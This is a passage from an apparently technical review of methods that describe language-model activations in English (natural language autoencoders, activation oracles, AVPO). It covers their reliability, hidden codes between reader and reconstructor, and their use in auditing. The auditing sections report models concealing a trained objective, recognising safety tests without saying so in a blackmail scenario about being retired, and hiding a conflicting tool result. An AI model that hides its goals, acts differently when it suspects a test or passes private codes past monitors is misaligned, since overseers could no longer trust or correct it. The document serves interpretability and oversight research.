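UAV's component tests used two of these controls, the untrained projection and the missing soft token. Both evaluate the whole system, so they need a set of questions with known answers. The other controls also work on a single description.

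The strongest control is usually to swap in a real activation from another text, which has the usual properties of an activation but not the content in question. A random vector differs from a real activation in many ways, so the model reading it may fail just because the vector looks unnatural. Two texts may share a theme, so it's better to compare how often the claim appears over many swaps than to rely on one.

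The swaps also need checking. In the Pythia study, the researchers exchanged vectors between prompts of equal length. Of the 396 questions, 13 had no partner, so the code paired each with itself. The researchers repeated the test on the other 383 and got the same result.

Text on an unrelated subject can be a misleading control for a fine-tuned model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* asks models that conceal a secret word unrelated questions, such as what 15 times 27 is. If an oracle often names the secret word on these questions, the paper treats that as a sign of prior bias or fabrication. But a model trained to keep a secret may represent it all the time, as the NLA tests with "moon", "ship" and "snow" suggest. Comparing models with different secrets, as in those tests, separates a real signal from the oracle's default answer, which unrelated text alone can't do.

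An oracle's strong default answer can also hide a real dependence on the activation. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles for Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" before it answered ranked a sycophantic case above a non-sycophantic one about 83% of the time. So for yes-or-no questions, these scores are a better test of dependence than the answer.

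Repeated sampling is the easiest control. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a concealed word ten times per activation and kept an answer only if at least eight samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of items passed the filter. That leaves about 18 correct answers per 100 items, compared with 47 without the filter. The filter removes random errors but not systematic ones, because all ten samples can repeat the same default answer. A claim the samples agree on therefore still needs the test with another activation.

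### False claims in NLA descriptions

A description can pass these controls as a whole and still contain false claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on 40 conversations. The reconstructor rebuilt each activation from its own description and, separately, from the descriptions of eight other conversations. The activation's own description gave the closer match in all 320 comparisons.

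Another model then changed one claim in each description, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original description beat the altered one in only 60.2% of comparisons (standard error 6.7 points), where chance is 50%. The reconstructor therefore barely distinguished true claims from false ones, even though the descriptions identified their activations perfectly.

Geometry explains much of this. The reconstructor's output was already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one word moved the output by about 1.6 degrees, nearly at right angles to the existing error. The new error is therefore roughly

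$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06 \text{ degrees}$$

Denamganaï found that the false versions raised the error by an average of 0.06 degrees, which matches the prediction. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true raised it by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied which false claims appear in practice. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims and compare each with the text. Haiku was generally reliable but made some mistakes. They found four patterns, some more useful than others for judging a single claim.

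Descriptions get themes right more often than details. For a text about Korean history, a claim that it concerned records of the Joseon dynasty was more likely to be correct than a king's name or a supposed quotation. Even the false details were usually related to the text. For example, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the dynasty's official annals, which the text didn't name. Because details are less reliable, there is good reason to ignore quotations, names and dates that nothing else supports. But a correct theme is weaker evidence than a correct detail that the description depends on the activation, because each theme fits many texts and is easier to guess.

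Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at the last ten positions of each text and found that claims from the final position were more likely to be true if they also appeared at earlier positions. This is probably the most useful pattern for judging a single claim. But neighbouring activations contain much of the same information, so ten mentions aren't ten independent confirmations, and a claim the model makes by default, whatever the activation, would recur too.

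Some real signals may also be brief. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. A user who required a theme to recur across tokens would have discarded the references to deception, although they fit what had just happened.

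On average, deleting a true claim raised the reconstructor's error more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting a related one raised the error more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, so the change in error is only weak evidence about any single claim.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reached a similar conclusion by flipping claims instead of deleting them. If $z$ is a description and $z_{\neg c}$ is the same description with claim $c$ made false, the effect of the claim is

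$$\Delta(c) = r(z) - r(z_{\neg c})$$

$r$ measures how well the rebuilt activation matches the original, where 0 is the average match with the wrong activation and 1 is a perfect match. On another released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, whole descriptions scored 0.84, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims had an effect larger than 0.05. The 2% is a lower bound, because the method also missed most cases in which Dingeto knew the activation contained a particular topic. An effect on the reconstruction therefore gives a claim some support, but a claim may still be true without one.

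The rate of false claims stays roughly flat during training while the fraction of variance explained rises, so a better reconstruction score is no reason to expect fewer false claims. This pattern also doesn't help determine whether any particular claim is true.

All four patterns concern statements that someone can check against the text. Claims about what a model intends or suspects are harder to check, and nobody has shown that the same patterns hold for them.

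### Training for fewer false claims

One remedy is to reward true claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing took NLAs that had finished 500 rounds of reinforcement learning and trained them for 50 more with an additional reward. Claude Opus 4.8 read the text up to the activation, along with four continuations that Qwen3-8B might write, and gave each description a score $s$ from 1 to 9 for accuracy. Training then added

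$$\beta\,\frac{s - 5}{4}, \qquad \beta = 0.0213$$

to the usual reward for reconstruction. A score of 5 changes nothing, and lower scores count against the description. They chose $\beta$ so that this term caused about half of the variation in the total reward.

Checkable claims became substantially more accurate, but the descriptions became less likely to name concepts that the researchers had injected into the model. Other test results did not meaningfully decline.

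When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer of them, mainly because the descriptions became vaguer. One source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as the prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA trained with the penalty throughout described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is true but leaves out most of what a reader would want to know. When they applied the penalty briefly, the vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

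The reward also doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from a fact that the activation contains, because the judge checks claims against text. Claims about the model's inner state don't affect the reward, since the judge can't check them. A drop in errors about the text therefore doesn't show that statements about the model's intentions have become more reliable.

Rewarding descriptions for depending on the activation is also difficult. Dingeto trained an NLA to write claims that affected the reconstruction. The NLA's score on that measure rose, but an independent check of individual claims showed no improvement. The NLA had mostly merged and rearranged sentences, which changed what the measure counted.

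Zhao and colleagues separate reading the activation from answering questions about it. Their method, AVPO (activation verbalization through preference optimization), has two stages:

1. A projection and a tuned reader turn the activation into a reconstruction of the source text, without seeing any question.
2. A separate, unmodified model answers questions using only that reconstruction.

If an answer is wrong, a user can check the reconstruction to see whether the fact was missing or the second model misread it. The preference training described earlier improves the first stage. Its reward is weighted 35% on questions about the gist, 35% on questions about details, and 30% on matching the names and numbers in the source. Compared with the strongest earlier method, AVPO gained up to 17.1 percentage points on gist and 9.3 on detail. Training only on the preferred reconstructions, without contrasting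 them with rejected ones, hardly helped.

The researchers also tried it on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a kind of text that wasn't in the training data. All the methods read activations from Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Invented a name | Correct name | Age within two years | Correct sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV | 87% | 8% | 32% | 100% |
| Activation oracle | 99% | 1% | 33% | 99% |
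| LatentQA | 90% | 9% | 39% | 100% |
| AVPO before preference training | 6% | 0% | 49% | 96% |
| AVPO after four rounds | 10% | 3% | 27% | 70% |
| Answering model with no text | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

AVPO invents far fewer names than the other methods, and its two-stage design is a likely cause. When the reconstruction contains no name, the second model can decline to answer, while the other methods almost always give a name. Preference training can't be the reason, because the rate of invented names was already 6% before it began. AVPO still recovers hardly any correct names, so the improvement comes from giving no name instead of a false one.

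Preference training also worsened the results on age and sex. Accuracy on sex fell to 70%, the same as with no text. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the reward rarely emphasised such attributes. AVPO also produces longer and more repetitive reconstructions. It is better suited to finding out what a text was broadly about than to recovering particular facts.

### Hidden coding between the reader and the reconstructor

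The two halves of an NLA could also develop a private code in readable English. Suppose the reader writes "mirror" whenever a story is about a sailor, and the reconstructor learns to turn "mirror" back into the activation for a sailor. The word helps the reconstruction even though the story contains no mirror.

To look for such codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the descriptions in ways that should preserve their meaning and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. If the exact wording carries hidden information, changing the wording should destroy that information.

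- **Paraphrase** replaces the reader's choice of words.
- **Shuffling** the bullet points removes information hidden in their order.
- **Translation** into French replaces nearly all the words.

Each of these edits caused only a small loss, and the loss didn't grow during training. Shortening the descriptions or removing contradictions caused larger losses, but those changes also remove content, so they provide little evidence about whether the descriptions contain hidden codes.

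Denamganaï also found little sign of a private vocabulary. A rewrite by a model outside the pair typically moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description. However, 5% of the rewrites moved it by more than a quarter of that distance, and reading them didn't reveal why. Shuffling all the words moved it by 15.2%. Denamganaï takes this as evidence of a convention about word order, but ordinary English also depends on word order, so shuffling should cause some loss even without such a convention.

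Paraphrase and translation tests can miss a code that uses the meaning of a false claim instead of its wording. For example, if a false claim about a mirror encodes a sailor, a paraphrase may change "mirror" to "looking glass" and a translation may change it to "miroir", but a reconstructor that treats these words as equivalent can still recover the sailor. A small loss after rewording therefore rules out codes based on spelling, order or unusual word choice, but not codes made of false statements.

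Dingeto found codes of that kind in small artificial systems. The texts came from templates with slots, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction depended on some claims more often than those claims were true, by 30 to 80 percentage points. One code used a slot whose value the model hadn't read yet, so the activation couldn't have contained it.

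Replacing the reconstructor with one that had never seen the pair's descriptions exposed the codes. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. If the new reconstructor had simply been worse, true claims would have lost their effect too.

In the artificial systems, training the subject model to keep chosen facts easy to decode removed the codes. But this training changes the model being studied and covers only facts chosen in advance. It also worked less well on Pythia-160M, where a new NLA stated those facts correctly only 44% to 46% of the time.

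For an existing NLA, an independent reconstructor is the more practical check. It can learn from texts that the NLA didn't write, such as the warm-start summaries. If a claim helps the original reconstructor but not the new one, a user should not accept the claim as written.

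## Separating the model's internal state from the text it has read

A description can depend on the activation and still contain nothing about the subject model beyond the text in its prompt. Suppose an activation comes from the words "United States" and the reader, asked about the country's currency, answers "the dollar". Swapping in the activation for "Japan" would change the answer. But the reader may only have recovered the words "United States" from the activation, which is text inversion, and then answered using what it learned in its own training. The answer therefore doesn't show whether the subject model has learned the currency. The two-step test with Plato has the same weakness, since a reader that recovers "the author of *The Republic*" can supply the name itself.

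*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) defines privileged information as information that is accessible from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Anyone who already has the prompt needs descriptions of activations mainly for this information.

### Doing as well without the activations

Earlier researchers had tested both Patchscopes and LatentQA on six relations, such as a country and its currency or an athlete and their sport. Li and colleagues repeated these tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. They added a baseline in which the same model, without extra training, got the input text and the question but no activation. They counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

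| Method | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Reader trained on LatentQA | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text and question only | 64% | 68% |

The tie on Llama doesn't prove that the trained reader ignored the information encoded in the subject's activations. The subject and the reader started as the same model, so a reader that accurately reported this information would also score about 64%. The benchmark can't distinguish such a reader from one that recovers the text and answers using its own weights.

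Li and colleagues then checked whether activations contain enough of the text for the second route to work. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its layer-15 activations, then gave an ordinary Llama only the reconstruction and the question. With activations from every token position, this method also averaged 64%. The LatentQA reader still scored 8 points higher on questions about athletes' sports and positions, but that may only be because it was trained to answer briefly and the answer had to appear within 20 tokens.

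A single activation preserves less of the text. The best reconstructions from one activation led to an average accuracy of about 31%, compared with 38% for Patchscopes. But Patchscopes was again counted as correct if any entry layer produced the right answer. With one source layer and one entry layer, it averaged less than 10%.

### Facts that only one of the models has learned

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the subject on biographies of people who don't exist. Each person had six attributes, including a country of origin and a favourite food, and the reader had no training on any of them. In one version the attributes fitted stereotypes about the person's name, in another the researchers shuffled them between people, and in a third both the names and the attributes were made up. These are the averages over the six attributes for Llama:

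| Version | Text and question only | Patchscopes | LatentQA reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled attributes | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The LatentQA reader was apparently guessing from people's names. In the first version, it named the right country for 72% of people, compared with 36% from text alone, which suggested that it was using information from the subject model. After shuffling, it was right for 3%. When it was given activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, although that model had never learned the original ones. Most of the remaining 12% for Patchscopes comes from sports and board games, where there are few plausible answers and the method gets many tries.

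Li and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which the reader had been trained on facts that the subject model had not. They trained the reader on made-up biographies and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on them. The LatentQA reader still answered 27% of the questions correctly, and Patchscopes answered 37%. When the subject model had also been trained on the biographies, LatentQA answered 24% correctly and Patchscopes 35%.

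The paper argues that a faithful reader should have scored zero when the subject had learned none of the facts. This is too strict if each attribute had at most ten possible values, as in the biographies used for training, because a guess among them would be right at least a tenth of the time. But the comparison is still damaging because the readers did no better when the subject had learned the facts than when it hadn't, though the two tests may not have covered the same people. A linear probe on the activations of the subject that had learned the facts scored only 25%, so those activations may not have contained the facts in an accessible form.

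Karvonen and colleagues got a better result with activation oracles. They rebuilt the shuffled version with 100 people and gave the oracle activations from the prompt "My name is" followed by a name. On open models, accuracy was about 5% for a reader with no oracle training and about 14% for the oracle. Since the facts were in neither the prompt nor the oracle's training data, the improvement is evidence that the oracle read some of them from the activations. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but its results were similar across the different sets of training data.

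The subject models themselves answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these facts correctly but were close to chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. A low score for the reader can therefore mean that the activation doesn't clearly represent the fact, rather than that the reader failed to report it.

### What activation oracles miss

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the released oracles on questions a safety researcher might ask, mostly about Qwen3-32B as it reasoned through problems. About half of the answers (49.4%) were generic. One such answer was that the model was uncertain about the accuracy of its initial calculation, which fits almost any arithmetic problem.

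More specific answers were often wrong. For a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". For one about ice cubes in a frying pan, it mentioned the number of eggs laid by two hens. The first answer also concerns arrangements, so a user who didn't know the problem could easily believe it.

About 600,000 of the oracle's million training examples train it to predict words before or after the activation, so it practices text inversion directly. Jakkli and colleagues therefore designed tests in which nearby words don't give the answer. In one, the oracle had to predict the result of a calculation from activations taken just before Qwen wrote it. The oracle kept answering "10" or "12", even when the result was 138 or −8,369.

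Another test used logic and arithmetic problems, each in two versions, one of which lacked a crucial piece of information. The researchers inserted identical neutral phrases into the solutions to both versions and gave the oracle the activations from those phrases. When asked whether information was missing, the oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 pairs, and it never identified what was missing. Neither this test nor the earlier arithmetic test used a probe to check whether the activations contained the answer, so it isn't clear how much of the failure was due to the oracle.

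The test for sycophancy did include a probe. The oracle had to distinguish ordinary cases from those in which Qwen's reasoning defended the user's preferred answer without mentioning the user. Its AUC, the chance of ranking a sycophantic case above an ordinary one, was at most 0.60. The probe reached 0.77, but it was scored on its own training data, which inflates the score.

Bauer and colleagues attribute Jakkli and colleagues' near-chance result to the oracle's tendency to answer "No", which hid a much stronger signal in their own test. This explanation is incomplete, because AUC doesn't normally depend on the threshold between "Yes" and "No". It would hold if Jakkli and colleagues had calculated AUC from the oracle's final answers. Otherwise, the difference more likely comes from the prompts or the models.

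The oracles did better at explaining why Qwen was about to abandon a line of reasoning, but mostly by text inversion. Jakkli and colleagues edited the earlier reasoning so that Qwen would change course for a different reason, but left the tokens that supplied the activations unchanged. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases, each time repeating a keyword from just before those tokens. The keyword must therefore have reached the oracle through the activations, but anyone reading the text would have found it too.

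The oracle's own knowledge was a problem on topics that Chinese models censor. The oracle was a fine-tuned Qwen, and its answers without activations were comparable to or better than its answers with them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the study, recommends that every evaluation of an oracle include a run without activations.

### Training on questions that the text doesn't answer

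To improve the training data, Bauer and colleagues propose that each question should be answerable from the activations but not through text inversion alone. To create such questions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning into a beginning and a continuation. Claude then wrote a question about the continuation that would be hard to answer from the words of the beginning but plausibly answerable from its activations.

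Replacing LatentQA with these questions raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310 above chance. Separately, using the model's own reasoning instead of web text for the nearby-word prediction task raised the score to 0.274. The complete recipe, which also uses more layers and a stronger injection, reached 0.435. The score for avoiding invented details rose from 69% to 85%, and the score for being specific rose from 0.076 to 0.205 above chance.

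The researchers describe the gains as marginal in capability but substantial in ease of use. Guessing also remains possible with the new questions. A language model can often predict how a solution will continue from its first few lines, and only Claude's judgement ensured that the questions were hard to answer that way. An oracle trained on them may partly learn to recover those first lines and infer the rest.

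### Identifying an activation without explaining it

NLAs don't need questions or answers, but their training objective has a related weakness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) distinguishes identifying an activation from characterising what it does. Its example is a description of a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as representing the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only those words. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news doesn't affect the score, nor does replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the claim does affect the reconstruction, training rewards it for bringing the vector closer to the original, whether or not it is true.

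Denamganaï reaches the same conclusion from the objective, which compares a reconstruction with one activation and never compares a true description of that activation with a false one. In the experiment with altered claims, a description containing a false claim was still matched to its activation among 40 candidates 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the original description.

Denamganaï also cites an early result from Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But linear probes were better at classifying the same activations than a judge relying on the descriptions. Both results can hold because choosing one candidate from 1,000 takes only $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits, which any few distinctive words can supply. Classification depends on a particular fact, which the description may leave out.

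Zhang and Turner tested the argument directly in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026). They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the summaries used for the warm start. The first used Claude's ordinary summaries, and the second used summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. After reinforcement learning, the fraction of variance explained was 0.70 for the first and 0.68 for the second. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims and 0.7% of the second's accurate. Reinforcement learning had lowered the first NLA's accuracy from 21%, its level after the warm start.

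This may be because the false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly. A third NLA, whose warm start contained only the paragraph about the end of the text, explained 0.67 of the variance, so the last words may be most of what identifies an activation. These NLAs were small and had little training data, and their error rates don't apply to larger ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the NLA's claims were accurate 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for other details, but its reconstructions explained less of the variance (0.61).

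An explanation of a model's behaviour should also help someone predict it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collects unexpected behaviours and tests which changes to the prompt remove them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's parameters were named `max` and `min`, and in 1 of 30 when they were renamed `a` and `b`.

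Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether a given change to the prompt would affect the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with access to an activation oracle, an NLA or SAE features than with the transcript alone. The outputs of these tools usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that changed and the behaviour. But for changes that did affect the behaviour, the NLA descriptions stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

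This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument, but the activations may also be part of the problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may carry little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, even a perfect description of them wouldn't have helped.

### The case for reconstruction

The best reply to Šekrst and Geld is that activations also contain the results of the model's own processing, and a description that mentions those results can improve the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, at the line break in a rhyming couplet, the NLA's description mentioned a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference to the model's running vector. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

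Šekrst and Geld accept that the word picks out a state that matters to the model. They argue that the steering experiment established this and the reconstruction score did not, because the score would have been just as high for a false description that led to the same vector. However, the steering experiment doesn't rule out that the reader recovered the first line and inferred the rhyme from it. The difference vector comes from the reconstructor, so the experiment shows only that the reconstructor can represent "mouse" and that changing the vector affects the rhyme.

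The models with the hidden words "moon", "ship" and "snow" provide stronger evidence, since the NLAs' descriptions differed between them even on identical text. As *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* argues, text inversion can't explain three different answers for the same text. The reader's knowledge can't explain them either, because the same unchanged reader described all three versions of a model.

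Descriptions can therefore contain internal information that the text lacks, even though the training objective doesn't guarantee it. But this evidence is about what information the model represents, whereas Šekrst and Geld mainly object to claims about what that information does. Finding "moon" in a description shows that the model represents the word, but not that the model is trying to conceal it.

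### Attributes that Qwen3-8B can't report from the text

Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions can help even when the answer is, in a sense, in the text. They chose three attributes that would help a model predict the next word but that a chat model has probably not learned to report:

- the age of a blog's author, in three groups
- the period of a book published between 1700 and 1920, in three eras
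- the native language of someone writing an essay in English, out of nine

Qwen3-8B had to name the attribute either from the text or from NLA descriptions of four to eight of its activations at random positions in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question.

Text inversion alone can't explain this, because a reader that only recovered the text would have given Qwen an imperfect copy of text it had already failed to use. The descriptions must have included either a conclusion about the attribute or clues to it in a more usable form.

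Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, as one would expect. If $Y$ is the attribute, $x$ the text and $h$ the activation that a fixed model computes from it, the data-processing inequality gives

$$I(Y; h) \le I(Y; x)$$

where $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another. Processing a text can't add information about its author. It can only make the information easier to extract, so the test measures what Qwen represents but can't report, not what is missing from the text.

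The reader may also have contributed. The original NLA recipe warm-starts the reader on summaries by a stronger model, and it may learn from these to comment on style or period in ways that ordinary Qwen doesn't. It could then recover some of the text and draw the conclusion itself. A useful control would be to train a copy of Qwen to write the same summaries from the text instead of the activations. If its summaries helped ordinary Qwen just as much, the benefit would come from the training rather than access to the activations.

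The results also give some support to the argument about identification. Accuracy on a book's period rose during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, then declined while the reconstruction reward kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details more useful for reconstruction replaced this information in the descriptions.

### Putting the answer in the activation but not in the text

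For a fixed model, the text determines the activation, so someone with the text and enough skill could in principle work out anything the activation reveals. To put an answer in the activation but not in the text, an experimenter has to change the model's weights or the activation itself.

The first option is to train several copies of the subject on different facts and run them all on the same prompt. Suppose $K$ copies learn different favourite foods for an invented person called Maria Silva. The prompt is always "My name is Maria Silva", and the reader gives one answer per activation. If $a_k$ is the food that copy $k$ has learned, and the reader gives that answer with probability $p(a_k)$ whichever copy the activation comes from, its average accuracy is

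$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(a_k) \le \frac{1}{K}$$

because the probabilities of different answers can't add up to more than one. With four copies, no combination of text inversion, stereotypes and lucky guesses can average more than 25% in the long run. A higher score means that the reader is using differences between the copies' activations. The limit applies only if the reader gets a single answer, so a method like Patchscopes, which counts a success in any of many outputs, would need a higher one.

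The reader must not have trained on any of the copies, or it could learn to recognise a copy from its activations and recall the answer. Li and colleagues suggest a variant that needs no invented facts and instead uses questions that the subject and the reader already answer differently. If the reader switches to the subject's answer when given the subject's activations, that is evidence that it is using the subject's knowledge.

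The second option is to change the activation directly. Denamganaï proposes adding a direction for a persona without changing the transcript, so that anyone with only the transcript can do no better than chance at identifying the persona. Jakkli and colleagues got a promising result in a similar set-up. When they steered a model weakly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the output, while a language model that read the output did not detect it. But steering can produce unnatural activations, and a reader might respond to a large artificial signal even if it cannot read ordinary ones. Denamganaï therefore recommends checking that steered activations resemble those the reader was trained on, and that the model's continuations show the intended persona.

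Hiding an instruction from the monitor is a more natural test but a less conclusive one. If the subject reads an instruction to adopt a persona and the monitor gets only the later conversation, the reader may recover the instruction's words from the activations. That would be text inversion, though it would be useful to an auditor who didn't have the full prompt.

Whichever option the experimenter chooses, they should first use a probe, tested on new examples, to check that the answer is in the activations. Otherwise, a failure is as hard to interpret as the oracle's repeated "10" and "12". The experimenter also needs a baseline in which the reader gets the text and the question but not the activation.

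Claims about a state's effects require a further step. Šekrst and Geld suggest editing such a claim, rebuilding the activation from the original and edited versions, and comparing the two reconstructions. If they are the same, the score provides no support for the claim. If they differ, the experimenter can add the difference to the model's running vector and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

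Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description stating that the task rewarded even numbers and changed "rewarded" to "penalized", which changed the model's choices. But the choices would change in the same way whether the edit altered a belief about the reward, a representation of the task's instructions, or a simple disposition towards certain numbers. To tell these apart, the experimenter would need a test where they lead to different behaviour, such as a new task with the same reward but a different kind of answer.

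## Using the descriptions to audit a model

An auditor looks for knowledge, goals or behaviour that a model's developers didn't intend and that may not show in its output. The largest audits based on descriptions of activations used NLAs, which scale the activation to a fixed length, insert it, and fine-tune the whole model that reads it. These audits show what such descriptions can reveal, but not what a small learned projection would achieve by itself.

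Nobody seems to have run such an audit with a learned projection and a frozen reader. Pepper and colleagues list recovering hidden objectives and detecting the effects of fine-tuning as future work. Their closest result is the two-step test described earlier, but they knew which name to search for, and an auditor usually doesn't. A frozen reader without a learned projection has been one of several tools that helped in audits of fine-tuned models.

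### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

A model that recognises a safety test may behave differently in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to retire it and is having an affair. In one run, the model decided against blackmail and did not mention a test in its written reasoning, but one description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

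To measure awareness of testing more widely, the researchers generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. A language model judged whether each description referred to a test, and the model being audited was counted as aware in a transcript if at least one description did. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

Nobody can observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers varied three things that should affect that belief. First, they compared tests with ordinary use. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware of being tested, and on seven of those ten the model's output never mentioned a test. Of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, two (4%) counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

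Second, they steered the model with a direction computed from a prompt that said the model was being tested. Adding the direction raised measured awareness of testing on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness. The increase is weak evidence, because any working reader should report an added concept. The decrease is more informative, because subtracting the direction reduced references to testing that had arisen without steering.

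Third, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

The direction of these results is more convincing than the percentages. Two positives in 50 transcripts are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with a rate slightly above 5% may not differ from ordinary use. The counting rule also magnifies the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly accepted one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware.

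The measure isn't calibrated either, so a score of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested. On the blackmail scenario, awareness appeared less often in the NLA's descriptions than in the model's own output. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's statement of awareness didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

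Šekrst and Geld object that all three manipulations would affect a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting in the same way as a belief about being tested. One of the published examples supports this objection. The judge counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, but a model can recognise the format of SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark, without concluding anything about its situation. An auditor mainly needs to know whether the model behaves differently when this state is weaker, which requires a separate experiment.

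### Replies in Russian to English prompts

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript where the model replied in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka", the first plausible cue in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian.

They then counted the names of languages in the descriptions for five transcripts, which ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The name of the reply's language appeared long before the model wrote anything in that language, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. A reader that mentioned foreign languages by default wouldn't produce this pattern.

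Because the references were so persistent, the researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. These are strong corroboration because their existence doesn't depend on the reader. Retraining the model without them would show whether they caused the behaviour.

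Researchers may not have needed the NLA to think of this explanation. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to two older Claude models, without giving the cause, and asked for five hypotheses. Opus 4.1 included the faulty data in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. On three other cases from the NLA paper, both models included the published explanation in their first three guesses at least eight times out of ten. The researchers knew the explanations when they described the behaviours, which may have made guessing easier. Still, the NLA may have helped in the Russian case mainly by providing evidence for one guess over others.

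### A model trained to hide its objective

A harder test is to give an auditor a model with a planted secret and see whether they can find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 mentioned earlier. Other researchers had first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the models that score answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and one against advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences while concealing that it was doing so.

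The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, depending on the run, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. To succeed, the agent had to establish in its report that the model knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models, not just find a habit such as putting chocolate in an omelette recipe.

Agents with an NLA found this root cause in some runs without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read descriptions across the response. Some described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models, most often those for the token that opens the assistant's turn. The SAE surfaced features for individual habits but not the idea that connected them, and it didn't reliably help.

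An NLA improved the agents' success rate when they had all the training data, but it added nothing when they had only the first-stage data, where a text search was already effective. Agents did better with the first-stage data alone than with all the data, because when they had everything they assumed that the problem came from later training and searched there. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of individual habits that agents found.

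The comparison with the SAE isn't entirely fair, because only the NLA started as a copy of the model under audit. The researchers also extended an earlier grading rule to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. This is reasonable for an audit without training data, but it helps agents that get their evidence from an NLA.

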